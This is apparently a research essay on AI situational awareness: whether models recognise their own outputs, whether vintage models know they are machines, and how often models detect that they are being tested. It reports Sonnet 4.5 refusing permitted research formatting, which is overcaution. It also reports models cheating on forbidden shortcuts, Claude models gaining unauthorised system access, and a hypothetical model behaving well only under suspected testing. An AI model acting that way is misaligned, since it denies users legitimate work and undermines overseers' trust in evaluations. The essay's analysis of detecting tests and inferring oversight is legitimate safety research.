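Companies often use models to grade answers, and many studies have found that models prefer their own answers. This is weak evidence that models recognise their own work, since a good model that prefers good answers will often choose its own without knowing who wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reports that in reproductions of four well-known studies, the graders' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent favouritism.

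Graders may still prefer their own answers partly because they recognise them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this preference is stronger when graders recognise their answers. St. Amand and colleagues trained one model to claim another's writing as its own, and the model then ranked that writing higher.

Telling a grader that an answer is its own can also affect the score. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports this effect in graders that showed no significant favouritism once the researchers had accounted for quality and strictness. The effect varies in size between models. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, telling that model that Claude had written a transcript changed its rating by less than 0.2 points out of ten.

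A model's judgment of whether a transcript comes from a test seems to depend little on which model is in the transcript. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), models scored real conversations from 0 (real use) to 1 (a test). The average score was 0.498 for conversations with models from the scorer's own family and 0.521 for the rest.

### Splitting a project into small pieces

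A developer could also divide a project into pieces too small to show its purpose. One copy of a model might prove an inequality, another might label passages, and a third might write a function that sorts records. Only a human planner would know how the pieces fit together. If the software cleared each copy's memory after every job, no copy could combine clues from several jobs.

Even a small piece of a research task can reveal a lot about the research. Souly and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format descriptions of their test scenarios, and it refused on the grounds that this would assist research involving deception or measuring harmful capabilities. They could have sent nonsense text with the same layout instead, but someone has to notice such problems and prepare a safe version of every piece.

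That preparation uses up human time, which automation is supposed to save. Carlsmith argues for automating alignment research because people are too slow and too few to do all of it. The developer could have an AI plan the project, but then that AI would have to know the project's purpose. Human planning may also add little to some projects. Chen and colleagues gave some of their agents ideas from human researchers as a starting point, and this did not improve the agents' results.

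Current systems tend to share information instead. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes an earlier set-up for automated alignment research in which each agent received a research direction and could read the others' files and findings. With this access, an agent can avoid repeating another agent's failed experiment or notice that one of the others' results undermines its own, which it could not do if it saw only its own piece of the work.

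Splitting a project into pieces could also hide mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments without intending any harm, partly because models with the same weights and training data tend to make related mistakes. If ten copies each approve one piece, the planner might count ten independent opinions, although all ten could have missed the same kind of error. No copy would have seen enough of the project to notice if the pieces did not fit together.

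Proofs and labelling are easy to split into parts, but they reveal little even when an AI sees the whole task. Splitting is much less useful for reading transcripts, the task that makes the AI's situation hardest to hide. Whether a model lied in its last message may depend on what it read in the first, so an AI that sees only one of them may be unable to tell.

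## What do models that have never read about AI take themselves to be?

Developers had taught most of the models tested so far that they are AIs, so nobody could tell whether the models would have worked it out themselves. A vintage model, trained only on text from before electronic computers existed, has not been taught this. It also lacks the knowledge of AI that the argument relies on, so it has little evidence except its own circumstances.

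Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in a talk called *Vintage Large Language Models*. Evans mainly wanted to use such models to test forecasts and inventions. For example, researchers could test whether a model that had read nothing written after 1989 could reinvent the web.

### How to build a model from 1930

The best-known vintage model is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The software that transcribed these texts from paper made many mistakes. In controlled experiments, models trained on such transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on transcriptions made by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

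Levine and colleagues post-trained talkie on questions and answers they made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works, because modern example dialogues would have taught it what a chatbot is. Later steps did use modern AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how well talkie followed instructions, and talkie then trained on a selection of its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

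In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried harder to keep modern ideas out of their model, TypewriterLM. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dating from 1700 to 1913. The example answers used in post-training could contain only words from an old source passage and a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". Even so, Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and people then checked them for modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946.

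Talkie's training text ends at a time when "computer" still meant a person who did calculations for a living, but people were already writing about artificial minds. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) discusses machines that might become conscious, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) gave English the word "robot". So talkie may well have the idea of a thinking machine, though it would have little reason to apply it to itself.

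### A man, quite possibly in London

ArisC, a LessWrong user, reports that talkie answers that it is a man when asked what it is, and that it claims to remember its childhood. This is an anecdote, and ArisC does not give the exact question or say how often talkie gave this answer.

The closest thing to a systematic test is described in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, by a historian who tried talkie before its release. The historian asked 70 separate copies about their profession, age and place of residence. The great majority said they were men, and a surprising number said they lived in London. They included physicians, journalists, gentlemen and compositors, roughly the sort of people who wrote or printed English books at the time. But these are questions for a human, so the answers show which human talkie plays by default, and talkie had little chance to say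 it was something else.

The historian also asked 100 copies what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. When the historian asked who was president of the United States, one reply named Buchanan and said that Lincoln was expected to succeed him. These mistakes are more telling than the claim to be a man, because talkie had the information to avoid them. The historian found that the underlying model has ample information about the 1920s, which is enough to rule out 1860. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, also found that talkie tends to sound more modern than a typical 19th-century text.

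Inferring "it is at least 1929" from "I know about 1929" is a much shorter step than inferring "I am a machine", yet talkie often failed to make the first inference. The historian suggests that the etiquette books made its conversation late Victorian. If so, it may have been answering as a character from those books without using its other knowledge.

Duvenaud had a similar impression. In a post that Landymore quotes in *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, Duvenaud noted that talkie has no system prompt (standing instructions that could tell it what it is) and that, as far as the team could tell, such models are "not smart enough yet" to work out their cut-off date by introspection.

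### Small models, leaks and modern teachers

An obvious explanation for talkie's mistakes is that it isn't very capable. Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about historical events from before their cut-off dates, and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and showed some real knowledge of the event. The conversational version of talkie met this standard for 34.5% of events, and the best version of TypewriterLM for 6.2%. On *Chronologic*, recent reasoning models scored above 90% on fill-in-the-blank and knowledge questions, while talkie seemed to struggle with the complexity of the fill-in-the-blank questions. Larger vintage models have been slow to arrive. In September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments* (Varnum et al., 2026) still described talkie as one of the largest.

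These models were also trained on some text from after their cut-off dates. Talkie shows knowledge of Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM showed knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and traced this to a long-running publication. The library's catalogue gave only the year the series began, so the filter let later volumes through. An article about computers could get in the same way. Such leaks seem rare, at least for major events. By a looser standard that ignored the year, talkie showed knowledge of 53.3% of the events before its cut-off and 0.9% of those after it.

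Claude's part in post-training is harder to assess. Levine and colleagues say that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes talkie less true to its period, and an earlier 7-billion-parameter version spoke in lists after this training. Claude might have taught talkie to talk like a modern assistant, or to play a person from the past more consistently.

Low ability can explain why talkie claims to be a man, but leaked text about computers cannot, because it would make it easier for talkie to work out what it is. If a future vintage model says it is a machine, leaks and modern teachers will be a bigger problem, because the model may have picked this up from them.

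### What today's assistants were taught to say

Today's assistants readily say that they are AIs. Šekrst traced this habit in OLMo 2 to post-training, but had expected the model to learn it earlier, from the chatbot conversations in its pretraining text. After 147 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo sometimes spoke as an AI. The rate soon levelled off, staying between 6 and 45 of every 1,250 continuations until pretraining ended at four trillion tokens. About three quarters of these cases came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot. Training on a further 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues then made OLMo speak as an AI much more often.

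If OLMo had been inferring what it was from its training text, more text should have helped. But it had only about a billion parameters, and a model that is continuing a text is unlikely to mention what it is, even if it could work it out. So Šekrst's result is good evidence about where the habit came from, but weaker evidence about what a larger model could infer.

Models also get their own names wrong in ways that look more like repetition than deduction. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports on 190 models' answers to short questions such as "Who are you?" About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. DeepSeek V3 said it was ChatGPT. Asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in response to one prompt and DeepSeek in response to another. A model would often encounter these names in text written by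 or about chatbots.

When an assistant says that it is an AI, we learn very little about whether it could have worked that out for itself. Suppose an assistant that could work it out would say it is an AI 99% of the time, and one that had only learned the phrase would say it 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so hearing the statement should barely change our estimate of which kind of assistant we have.

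The model talkie would probably call itself a man by default whether or not it could work out that it is an AI, so its default answer is weak evidence of whether it could. Šekrst similarly argues that a model's trained denials of consciousness are no better as evidence than its trained claims to be conscious.

### Taking AI out of modern text

A developer who wants an ignorant research assistant would probably find it more practical to delete the parts about AI from modern text than to start with Victorian books. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for models of 6.9 billion parameters in *Alignment Pretraining*. Their filter removed documents that discuss AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text.

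The deletion reduced general ability only slightly. After identical post-training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard benchmarks and the unfiltered model averaged 49%. This is some evidence that removing the clues would not ruin a model, but none of the benchmarks tests AI research, where the missing knowledge would matter most.

Tice and colleagues studied whether reading about badly behaved AIs makes a model behave badly. Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action in 45% of one set of invented scenarios, and the filtered model did so in 31%. The prompts told the models that they were AI assistants, so the main results do not show what the filtered model would have taken itself to be if they had not.

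The models are public, so another researcher could ask the filtered one about itself without telling it that it is an AI. The version from before post-training would be better for this, because Tice and colleagues post-trained the other versions on about two million modern example conversations, which may well have taught them to describe themselves as AIs.

Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave the model with a lot of information about software, websites and automation, which would make "I am a computer program" a much more natural idea for it than for talkie.

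### A better test

A decisive experiment would need a vintage model that reasons far better than talkie. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would still be far behind current models. Evans suggested having a weaker vintage model write more training text, which would add to the supply without bringing in modern ideas.

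Post-training would have to avoid modern ideas too. Levine and colleagues hope to replace Claude with vintage models as judges. A model that learns to talk from etiquette manuals may also learn that it is a gentleman, so the example dialogues should not identify who is answering.

The researchers could then give many copies of the model nothing but tasks. One group would get work that a clerk in 1930 could have done by post, such as translating letters and checking sums. The other group would get similar work along with evidence that no clerk could be doing it, such as a note that the last answer, a summary of a 500-page report, arrived forty seconds after the report was sent. At the end, the researchers would ask each copy to describe what had been producing the answers and explain how it could tell. The question should not suggest either a person or a machine.

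| Answer after ordinary tasks | Answer after impossible tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A person | The model keeps to its default |
| A person | Something that reads and writes faster than people can | The model used the evidence |
| A machine | A machine | Leaked text or post-training supplied the answer |

Šekrst judges a model's report about its inner states by whether the report would have changed if the facts had been different, and the comparison adapts that test. The researchers should decide in advance which answers count as correct, since a model without the word "AI" might describe itself accurately in unfamiliar terms.

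To test the restricted claim, the model would also have to do alignment research, so the researchers would need to teach it about language models in the prompt, perhaps with a textbook chapter that never mentions the reader. Weak evidence suggests that a vintage model could learn a new field this way. When Levine and colleagues showed talkie some example programs in the modern programming language Python, it wrote a few very simple ones. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

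If a model learned from the chapter what language models are and then concluded that it was one, developers could no longer count on leaving AI out of the pretraining data to keep a model from working out its situation. If the model still believed it was a clerk, a more capable one might still work out what it was from the same tasks.

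## How often do current models recognise that they are being tested?

Unlike vintage models, today's assistants can identify themselves as AIs, and most were trained on a good deal of text about how companies test AIs. They still have to work out whether each exchange is a test or real use. Researchers have measured this ability more than any other part of situational awareness. Some ask models outright whether they are being tested, while others look for signs that a model has considered the possibility unprompted, and the two methods give very different results.

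### Asking models outright

Joe Needham and colleagues carried out the first systematic study in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test or from real use. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps.

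EvalDetectBench, which Li and colleagues released in September 2026, uses the same method with newer material. Of its 746 transcripts, 413 come from tests, including ones that AI companies now use in their safety reports. The other 333 come from real conversations and coding sessions, many of which users shared online. After reading a transcript, a model answers up to five questions about the transcript's origin. Some questions mention testing, and others are indirect, such as whether the person asking already seems to know what a good answer would look like. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

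Questions that work well for one model can be almost useless for another. Li and colleagues therefore chose questions for each model separately, trying every combination of up to five from a list of 20 on a fifth of the transcripts. A model's answers to different questions can also conflict. GPT-5.4 almost never said that certain realistic coding and office tasks were meant to measure performance, yet it usually said that they came from a test. Both answers are understandable, since a good test of office work involves doing office work, but they mean there is no single figure for how often GPT-5.4 recognises a test.

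With the best questions for each model, all 12 models did much better than chance:

| Developer | AUROC, from oldest to newest model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open-weight models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

At each of the three companies, the newest model did best. Anthropic's improvement may be partly due to size, because its oldest model in the comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, is small. Its newest, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in early 2026, so a model could probably beat 0.89 by the end of the year.

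AUROC measures only how well the scores rank tests above real use, so an AUROC of 0.89 does not mean that 89% of the answers are right. A model could rate every real conversation as a probable test and still get a perfect AUROC, as long as it gave the actual tests even higher scores. Li and colleagues chose this measure partly because asking a model about tests may raise its scores for every conversation, and a uniform increase would not change the ranking.

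However, this measure hides false alarms, and there were many. In a side experiment, six models judged real conversations between users and each of the six. On average, about half of their answers wrongly called the conversation a test. The share was 41% for conversations with Claude Opus 4.5, 53% for those with GPT models and 60% for those with Gemini models, whichever company's model was judging. The false alarms came mainly from the models' writing style rather than the users' requests. The effect persisted even when the researchers had the judging model rewrite the last part of each conversation.

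A model will seem better at recognising tests if researchers take their examples of real use from conversations with Claude. Li and colleagues estimated that which model was in the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change which models rank highest. They correct for this only lightly, because some of their groups of transcripts are small.

### Does recognition improve with size?

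*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied Needham's method to 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, well below the 0.819 that Needham and colleagues found for people.

On average, a model with ten times as many parameters scored only about 0.07 higher. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17. Letting a model reason at length before answering made no reliable difference.

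Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rises predictably with size in open-weight models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) examined 11 models from three families and found no such pattern. Within a family, the trend was uneven, and awareness sometimes fell as models got larger.

These results fit poorly with the idea that a model recognises a test by reasoning, since more time to reason should then have helped. But small models reason badly, so the result may not apply to the strongest ones. Instruction tuning may help because it trains a model on many prompts like those in benchmarks. That training could make a model good at spotting tests without improving its reasoning.

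### Recognising the test or the format

To check whether models were relying on format, Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts in the four combinations described in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, which include casual test questions and real requests laid out like a benchmark. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and some models that had seemed fairly good did no better than chance. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 0.676 to 0.508. It correctly identified over 90% of the benchmark-style test questions as tests, but it also mistook nearly all of the benchmark-style real requests for tests.

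When the researchers replaced questions with neutral paraphrases, 13 of 36 models became significantly less accurate at telling tests from real use. The same change pushed some models towards answering "test" and others towards "real use".

Singh and Chaudhary found that small models mostly cite formatting, and they also traced which tokens most influenced a model's judgement of whether it was being tested. In Phi-3 Mini, which has fewer than five billion parameters, the most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal. In the larger Phi-3 Medium, they accounted for about 45%. Larger models therefore seem to rely less on a few tokens, at least within this family.

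Developers can easily remove a telltale mark from a test, but it is much harder to remove a clue that runs through the whole text, such as a scenario in which every detail serves the examiner's purpose. If stronger models rely more on such clues, changing a test's layout will eventually stop preventing them from recognising it.

### When tests are rare

Whether a model can trust its own suspicion depends on how common tests are. Suppose a model correctly flags 90% of tests and wrongly flags 20% of real interactions. Used as a two-level score, these flags have an AUROC of 0.85, close to the results above. Suppose also that one interaction in 100 is a test. In 10,000 interactions, we would then expect:

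| | Tests | Real use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a test | 90 | 1,980 | 2,070 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 7,920 | 7,930 |

Only 90 of the 2,070 flagged interactions, or about 4%, are tests. The model is 4.5 times as likely to flag a test as a real interaction, so a flag raises the odds that an interaction is a test from 1:99 to about 1:22. For half its flags to be right, the model would have to cut its false alarm rate from 20% to about 0.9%.

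If half of all interactions were tests, the same flag would be right about 82% of the time. An unreleased model gets almost nothing but tests, while a model in wide use gets mostly real requests. A model usually can't tell which stage it is in without some clue to the date, so it may be unable to judge how likely its suspicion of being tested is to be correct.

Weak recognition can still make tests misleading. A model that wanted to misbehave unseen could behave well whenever it had the slightest suspicion that it was being tested. In the example, it would misbehave in 80% of real interactions but only 10% of tests, so the testers would underestimate the problem by a factor of eight. False alarms would make it miss some opportunities to misbehave, but they would not expose it.

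Many false alarms occur because real use can resemble a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that real users' mathematics questions often looked like tests to an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, because benchmarks are full of similar problems. Real requests from other software can look just as artificial. Li and colleagues dropped one of Needham's questions because it assumed that real use always involves a person talking to the model, so requests from a program that sorts a company's email would count as a test.

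A model can also be right that it is being tested but wrong to conclude that its actions won't affect real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

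A model in real use may also be under study. EvalDetectBench includes saved conversations from real use, which researchers now analyse. A model in one of those conversations could have concluded correctly that it was not in a test, but it would have been wrong to infer that nobody would ever examine its answers.

### What models say without being asked

All these figures describe capability. The earliest evidence about propensity was an anecdote from a 2024 test in which Claude 3 Opus had to find a sentence that researchers had hidden in a mass of unrelated text. It remarked that someone might have put the sentence there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

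Models began to mention that they might be in a test much more often once they wrote out their reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the evaluation group Apollo Research, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned this possibility in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. Models that didn't write out their reasoning mentioned it less than 1% of the time, but they had less room to do so and may have suspected a test just as often.

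A model's awareness of being tested can also grow during training. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that verbalised awareness rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures come from the model's system card, the report on capabilities and safety that a company publishes with a new model. They were measured on particular tests and don't apply to everything a model does.

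In October 2025, Anthropic reported a similar problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes the model's system card on three sets of extreme scenarios, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In all three sets, Haiku 4.5 often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not publish the full results. Because the scenarios were variations on the same three stories, the company thought the model had probably recognised them as tests in many other cases without saying so.

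*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment. The model had so often said it was being tested that the evaluator no longer considered the results reliable.

Models seem able to develop this habit without being trained on safety tests. As Li and colleagues report, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya found in 2026 that OpenAI's o3 came to reason about how it was being graded during training that rewarded only capability, not safe behaviour or talking about tests. In this kind of training, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, so a model that reasons about what the program will accept can earn more reward than one that reasons only about the task.

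This finding is the most direct evidence that ordinary training can turn a model's ability to recognise tests into a tendency to consider whether it is being tested. A developer could remove every safety test from a research assistant's training and still end up with an assistant that reasons about who is grading its work. But o3's pretraining data included text about graders and benchmarks, so the finding doesn't show that a model without this knowledge would do the same. Such a model would at least learn that some answers do better than others, and it might come to represent whatever decides this as a kind of examiner.

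### Looking for awareness that models do not mention

Because a model's output does not always show whether it has recognised a test, researchers also examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads a text. To find signs of evaluation awareness, they record the activations for prompts that suggest a test and for otherwise similar prompts that suggest real use, then take the average difference between the two. This difference is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can use it as a linear probe, which scores any new text by how far its activations lie along that direction.

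Nguyen and colleagues built such a probe for Llama 3.3 70B. On a standard set of questions about testing and real use, its AUROC was 0.816. Guessing from the length of the prompt scored only 0.584, and counting special characters scored 0.598, so the probe was picking up more than those two clues. They then applied it to four collections of deception tests:

| Collection | Share of prompts that the probe classed as tests |
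|---|---|
| Insider trading | 100% |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 94% |
| Role-playing | 81% |
| AI Liar | 37% |

The researchers suspect that the last collection did better because its prompts are short and describe realistic situations. If so, testers can do a good deal to hide a test from a model of this size, though this may not hold for models newer than Llama 3.3, which came out in 2024.

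Heidari and colleagues compared models' internal signals with their written answers. Probes of those signals distinguished tests from real conversations in all six open-weight models they studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in each network. But when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The models were not noticeably more likely to mention testing on the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like.

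This could mean that the model recognised the tests without saying so. The probe may instead have detected differences between benchmark questions and casual chat that the model made no use of. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the "test" end of the probe's direction while the model was writing, it mentioned testing more often. This shows that the direction can influence what a model says about tests, but doesn't show whether it normally does.

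Researchers examined the Olmo models at several stages of training. The base versions, which had only been pretrained, already had an internal signal that separated tests from real use. The signal became stronger when developers trained the models on example dialogues, then stayed about the same. The models also mentioned testing more often after this step. Among the larger Olmo models, the share of answers with some sign of awareness of being tested rose from 0.9% in the base version to 6.1% in the final reasoning version.

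### What Anthropic has found in newer models

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for leading models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that internal readings suggested private thoughts of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. It also breaks the results down by turn, meaning each time the model takes its part in the conversation:

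| Internal readings | What the model wrote | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|
| No awareness | No mention of a test | 83.0% |
| Unclear | – | 9.4% |
| Awareness | No mention of a test | 6.5% |
| No awareness | Mention of a test | 0.8% |
| Awareness | Mention of a test | 0.3% |

In the turns where the internal readings clearly showed awareness, the model mentioned it less than 5% of the time. But the internal readings also missed most of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test. Since both measures miss cases, the true rate may be higher than either one suggests.

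Later system cards report more awareness. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely separates tests from real use. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the models do not always put into words.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi predicted that future Opus models would get better at recognising tests but mention it less, partly because the obvious doesn't need saying. Sonnet 5 instead mentioned it more, although it belongs to a different line of models. Counting mentions is a poor way to track recognition, since a fall could mean that a model notices fewer tests or that it finds them too obvious to mention.

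The newest figures come from a different internal measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. An investigator with access to the audited model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judging model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the audited model privately treated the situation as a test and this affected something it did. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

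The definition is stricter than "considered that it might be a test", so the 43% is not directly comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview. The real prevalence is also unclear, according to cheema, because the system card's wording is confusing. All these transcripts came from tests, so the figure doesn't measure false alarms, and a model that treated all its work as a test would score 100%. We would need the same measurement on real use to know whether Mythos 5.2 is more perceptive than its predecessors or just more suspicious.

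### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave says that Claude may point out a suspected test but should act as if the consequences might be real. The main complaint cheema makes about the Mythos 5.2 card is that it hardly says whether the model behaves this way. An evaluator who knows that a model recognised 43% of the tests still doesn't know how far to adjust the results, or in which direction.

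Thezvi reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. Evaluation awareness had also shown only modest effects on the behaviour of Sonnet 5, another earlier model, when Anthropic published that model's system card.

Being told that it is in a test may change Fable 5.2's behaviour more than Fable 5.1's. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

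The experiment took a few days and covered only one environment. Of the prompt changes tried in an earlier post, peralice tested only the most revealing one, and later became less sure how to interpret the results. The line told the model that it was in a test, so the experiment measured how Fable 5.2 used that information, not whether it could have worked it out. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's full set of traps, yet it also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had a flaw. This is consistent with a model that recognises traps and is more careful in them, but one ordinary task is weak evidence.

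*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. We would expect the opposite from models that behave well only when they think someone is watching.

An agent's results depended on what it thought the test was for. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct aim of the test improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong aim made them substantially worse. For instance, an agent that thinks the test measures persistence might ignore a warning and continue when it should have stopped. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong aim.

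This may also help explain peralice's result, because Fable 5.2 learned from the added line both that it was taking a benchmark and roughly what the benchmark measured. Fable 5.1 had the same information and barely changed, so the models must also differ in how they use it. Current models often recognise that they are being tested without correctly identifying what the test is about.

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests and found that compliance fell by a similar amount whether the models were told that a grader would assess the response or that the situation was real. Both statements may have made the models more careful.

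### A question too specific to be real

The clearest published case of a model working out its situation step by step comes from BrowseComp, a test of how well models can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model came to suspect that it was being tested. This happened in 2 of 1,266 problems. The reasoning amounts to this:

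1. This question is oddly specific.
2. People who want to know something rarely ask questions like this, but people who write tests do.
3. So this is probably a test.
4. A few published tests consist of questions like this one.
5. So it is probably one of those, and BrowseComp fits.

Only step 1 depends on what the model observed. Steps 2 and 4 are general information that anyone could learn by reading about AI research. Steps 3 and 5 are conclusions about the model's own circumstances, so the reasoning makes the move from general to self-locating information that sceptics of concealment have in mind.

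A clue this specific can make a test likely even if tests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one interaction in 100 is a test, and that such a question appears in one test in ten but only one real request in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000, which raises the odds of a test from 1:99 to about 10:1. A general suspicion with a ratio of 4.5 would raise them only to about 1:22.

BrowseComp is an easy test to recognise, though. Each question needs a single answer that is hard to find but easy to check, and the details that make this possible also make the question strange. A request to suggest a better way of training honest models would not be strange in this way. The last two steps also depended on BrowseComp being public. A model in a private test could get as far as step 3 but could not name the test.

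All 1,266 problems came from the same test, so many of the others presumably contained the same kind of clue. Opus 4.6 could evidently infer from such a clue that it was being tested, but in nearly every case it either did not or did not act on the inference in a way that Anthropic noticed. It may have suspected a test more often than it said. Even so, a model that can recognise a test, and has many chances to, can go through hundreds of tasks without visibly doing so.

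None of the models in these studies recognises every test, even when researchers ask it directly. Some of the mistakes come from limited ability, and newer models make fewer of them. Others may occur because the same transcript could come from either a test or real use, which would limit the accuracy of even a more intelligent reader. An overall score can't separate these two causes. If the strongest models and careful human readers failed on the same transcripts, that would suggest that those transcripts didn't contain enough evidence.

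For a developer who wants to keep a research assistant from working out that it is under study, the assistant's rare successes matter more than its average performance, because an assistant that kept notes would need to work it out only once. If it independently had a 2-in-1,266 chance of doing so on each task, it would have about a four-in-five chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tasks.

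## What can an AI not learn about itself by reasoning?

An AI that works out that it is under study has learned something true of a great many AIs. It cannot conclude from this which of them it is or how people check its work. Those facts depend on choices that somebody could easily have made differently, so the AI cannot infer them from general knowledge of how companies build AIs. It can learn them only if they leave a trace in something it observes.

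### The numbers it runs on

The vintage model talkie has 13 billion parameters. If each is stored in 16 bits, a common format, the weights total 208 billion bits. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 1,000 × log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17,000, and usually far fewer because text is predictable. A bit of evidence typically halves the number of possibilities, so the prompt would leave nearly all of the 208 billion bits undetermined. Even at the maximum rate, the model would have to read about 12.5 billion tokens to learn its weights this way.

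The figure of 208 billion bits overstates the problem in one respect. Someone with the training code, the training text and the random numbers used at the start could rerun the training and get much the same weights. Those random numbers usually come from a single number called a seed, which may be only 32 bits long, short enough to state in two tokens. But an AI can't deduce the seed from the way companies generally train models, because almost any other seed would have worked as well. In principle, it could train a model from each of the roughly four billion possible seeds and see which model behaved like itself.

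Some facts about an AI's weights do not affect its behaviour. Two units in the same layer can usually swap places, along with their connections, without changing the output beyond tiny rounding differences. Specifying the order of 10,000 such units in a layer takes about 118,000 bits. An AI could study its own answers indefinitely without learning the order of its units.

Running on its weights does not enable an AI to state them. Similarly, a person's thoughts depend on the strengths of the connections between their brain cells, but nobody can list those strengths by thinking. An AI with access to the right server could open the file that contains its weights, but that would be observation rather than reasoning, and it would still need a reason to believe that the file was its own.

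### How people check its work

An AI can infer a good deal about oversight. A company that could lose money or its reputation through an AI's mistakes has a reason to check what the AI does, and many companies say publicly that they do. But the details of this oversight depend on choices that the AI does not see.

| What an AI could reasonably infer | What it could not infer |
|---|---|
| The company checks some of its work | Which interactions it checks |
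| Software does much of the checking, since people could not read everything | Which software, and what it looks for |
| More suspicious behaviour gets more attention | How suspicious it has to be |

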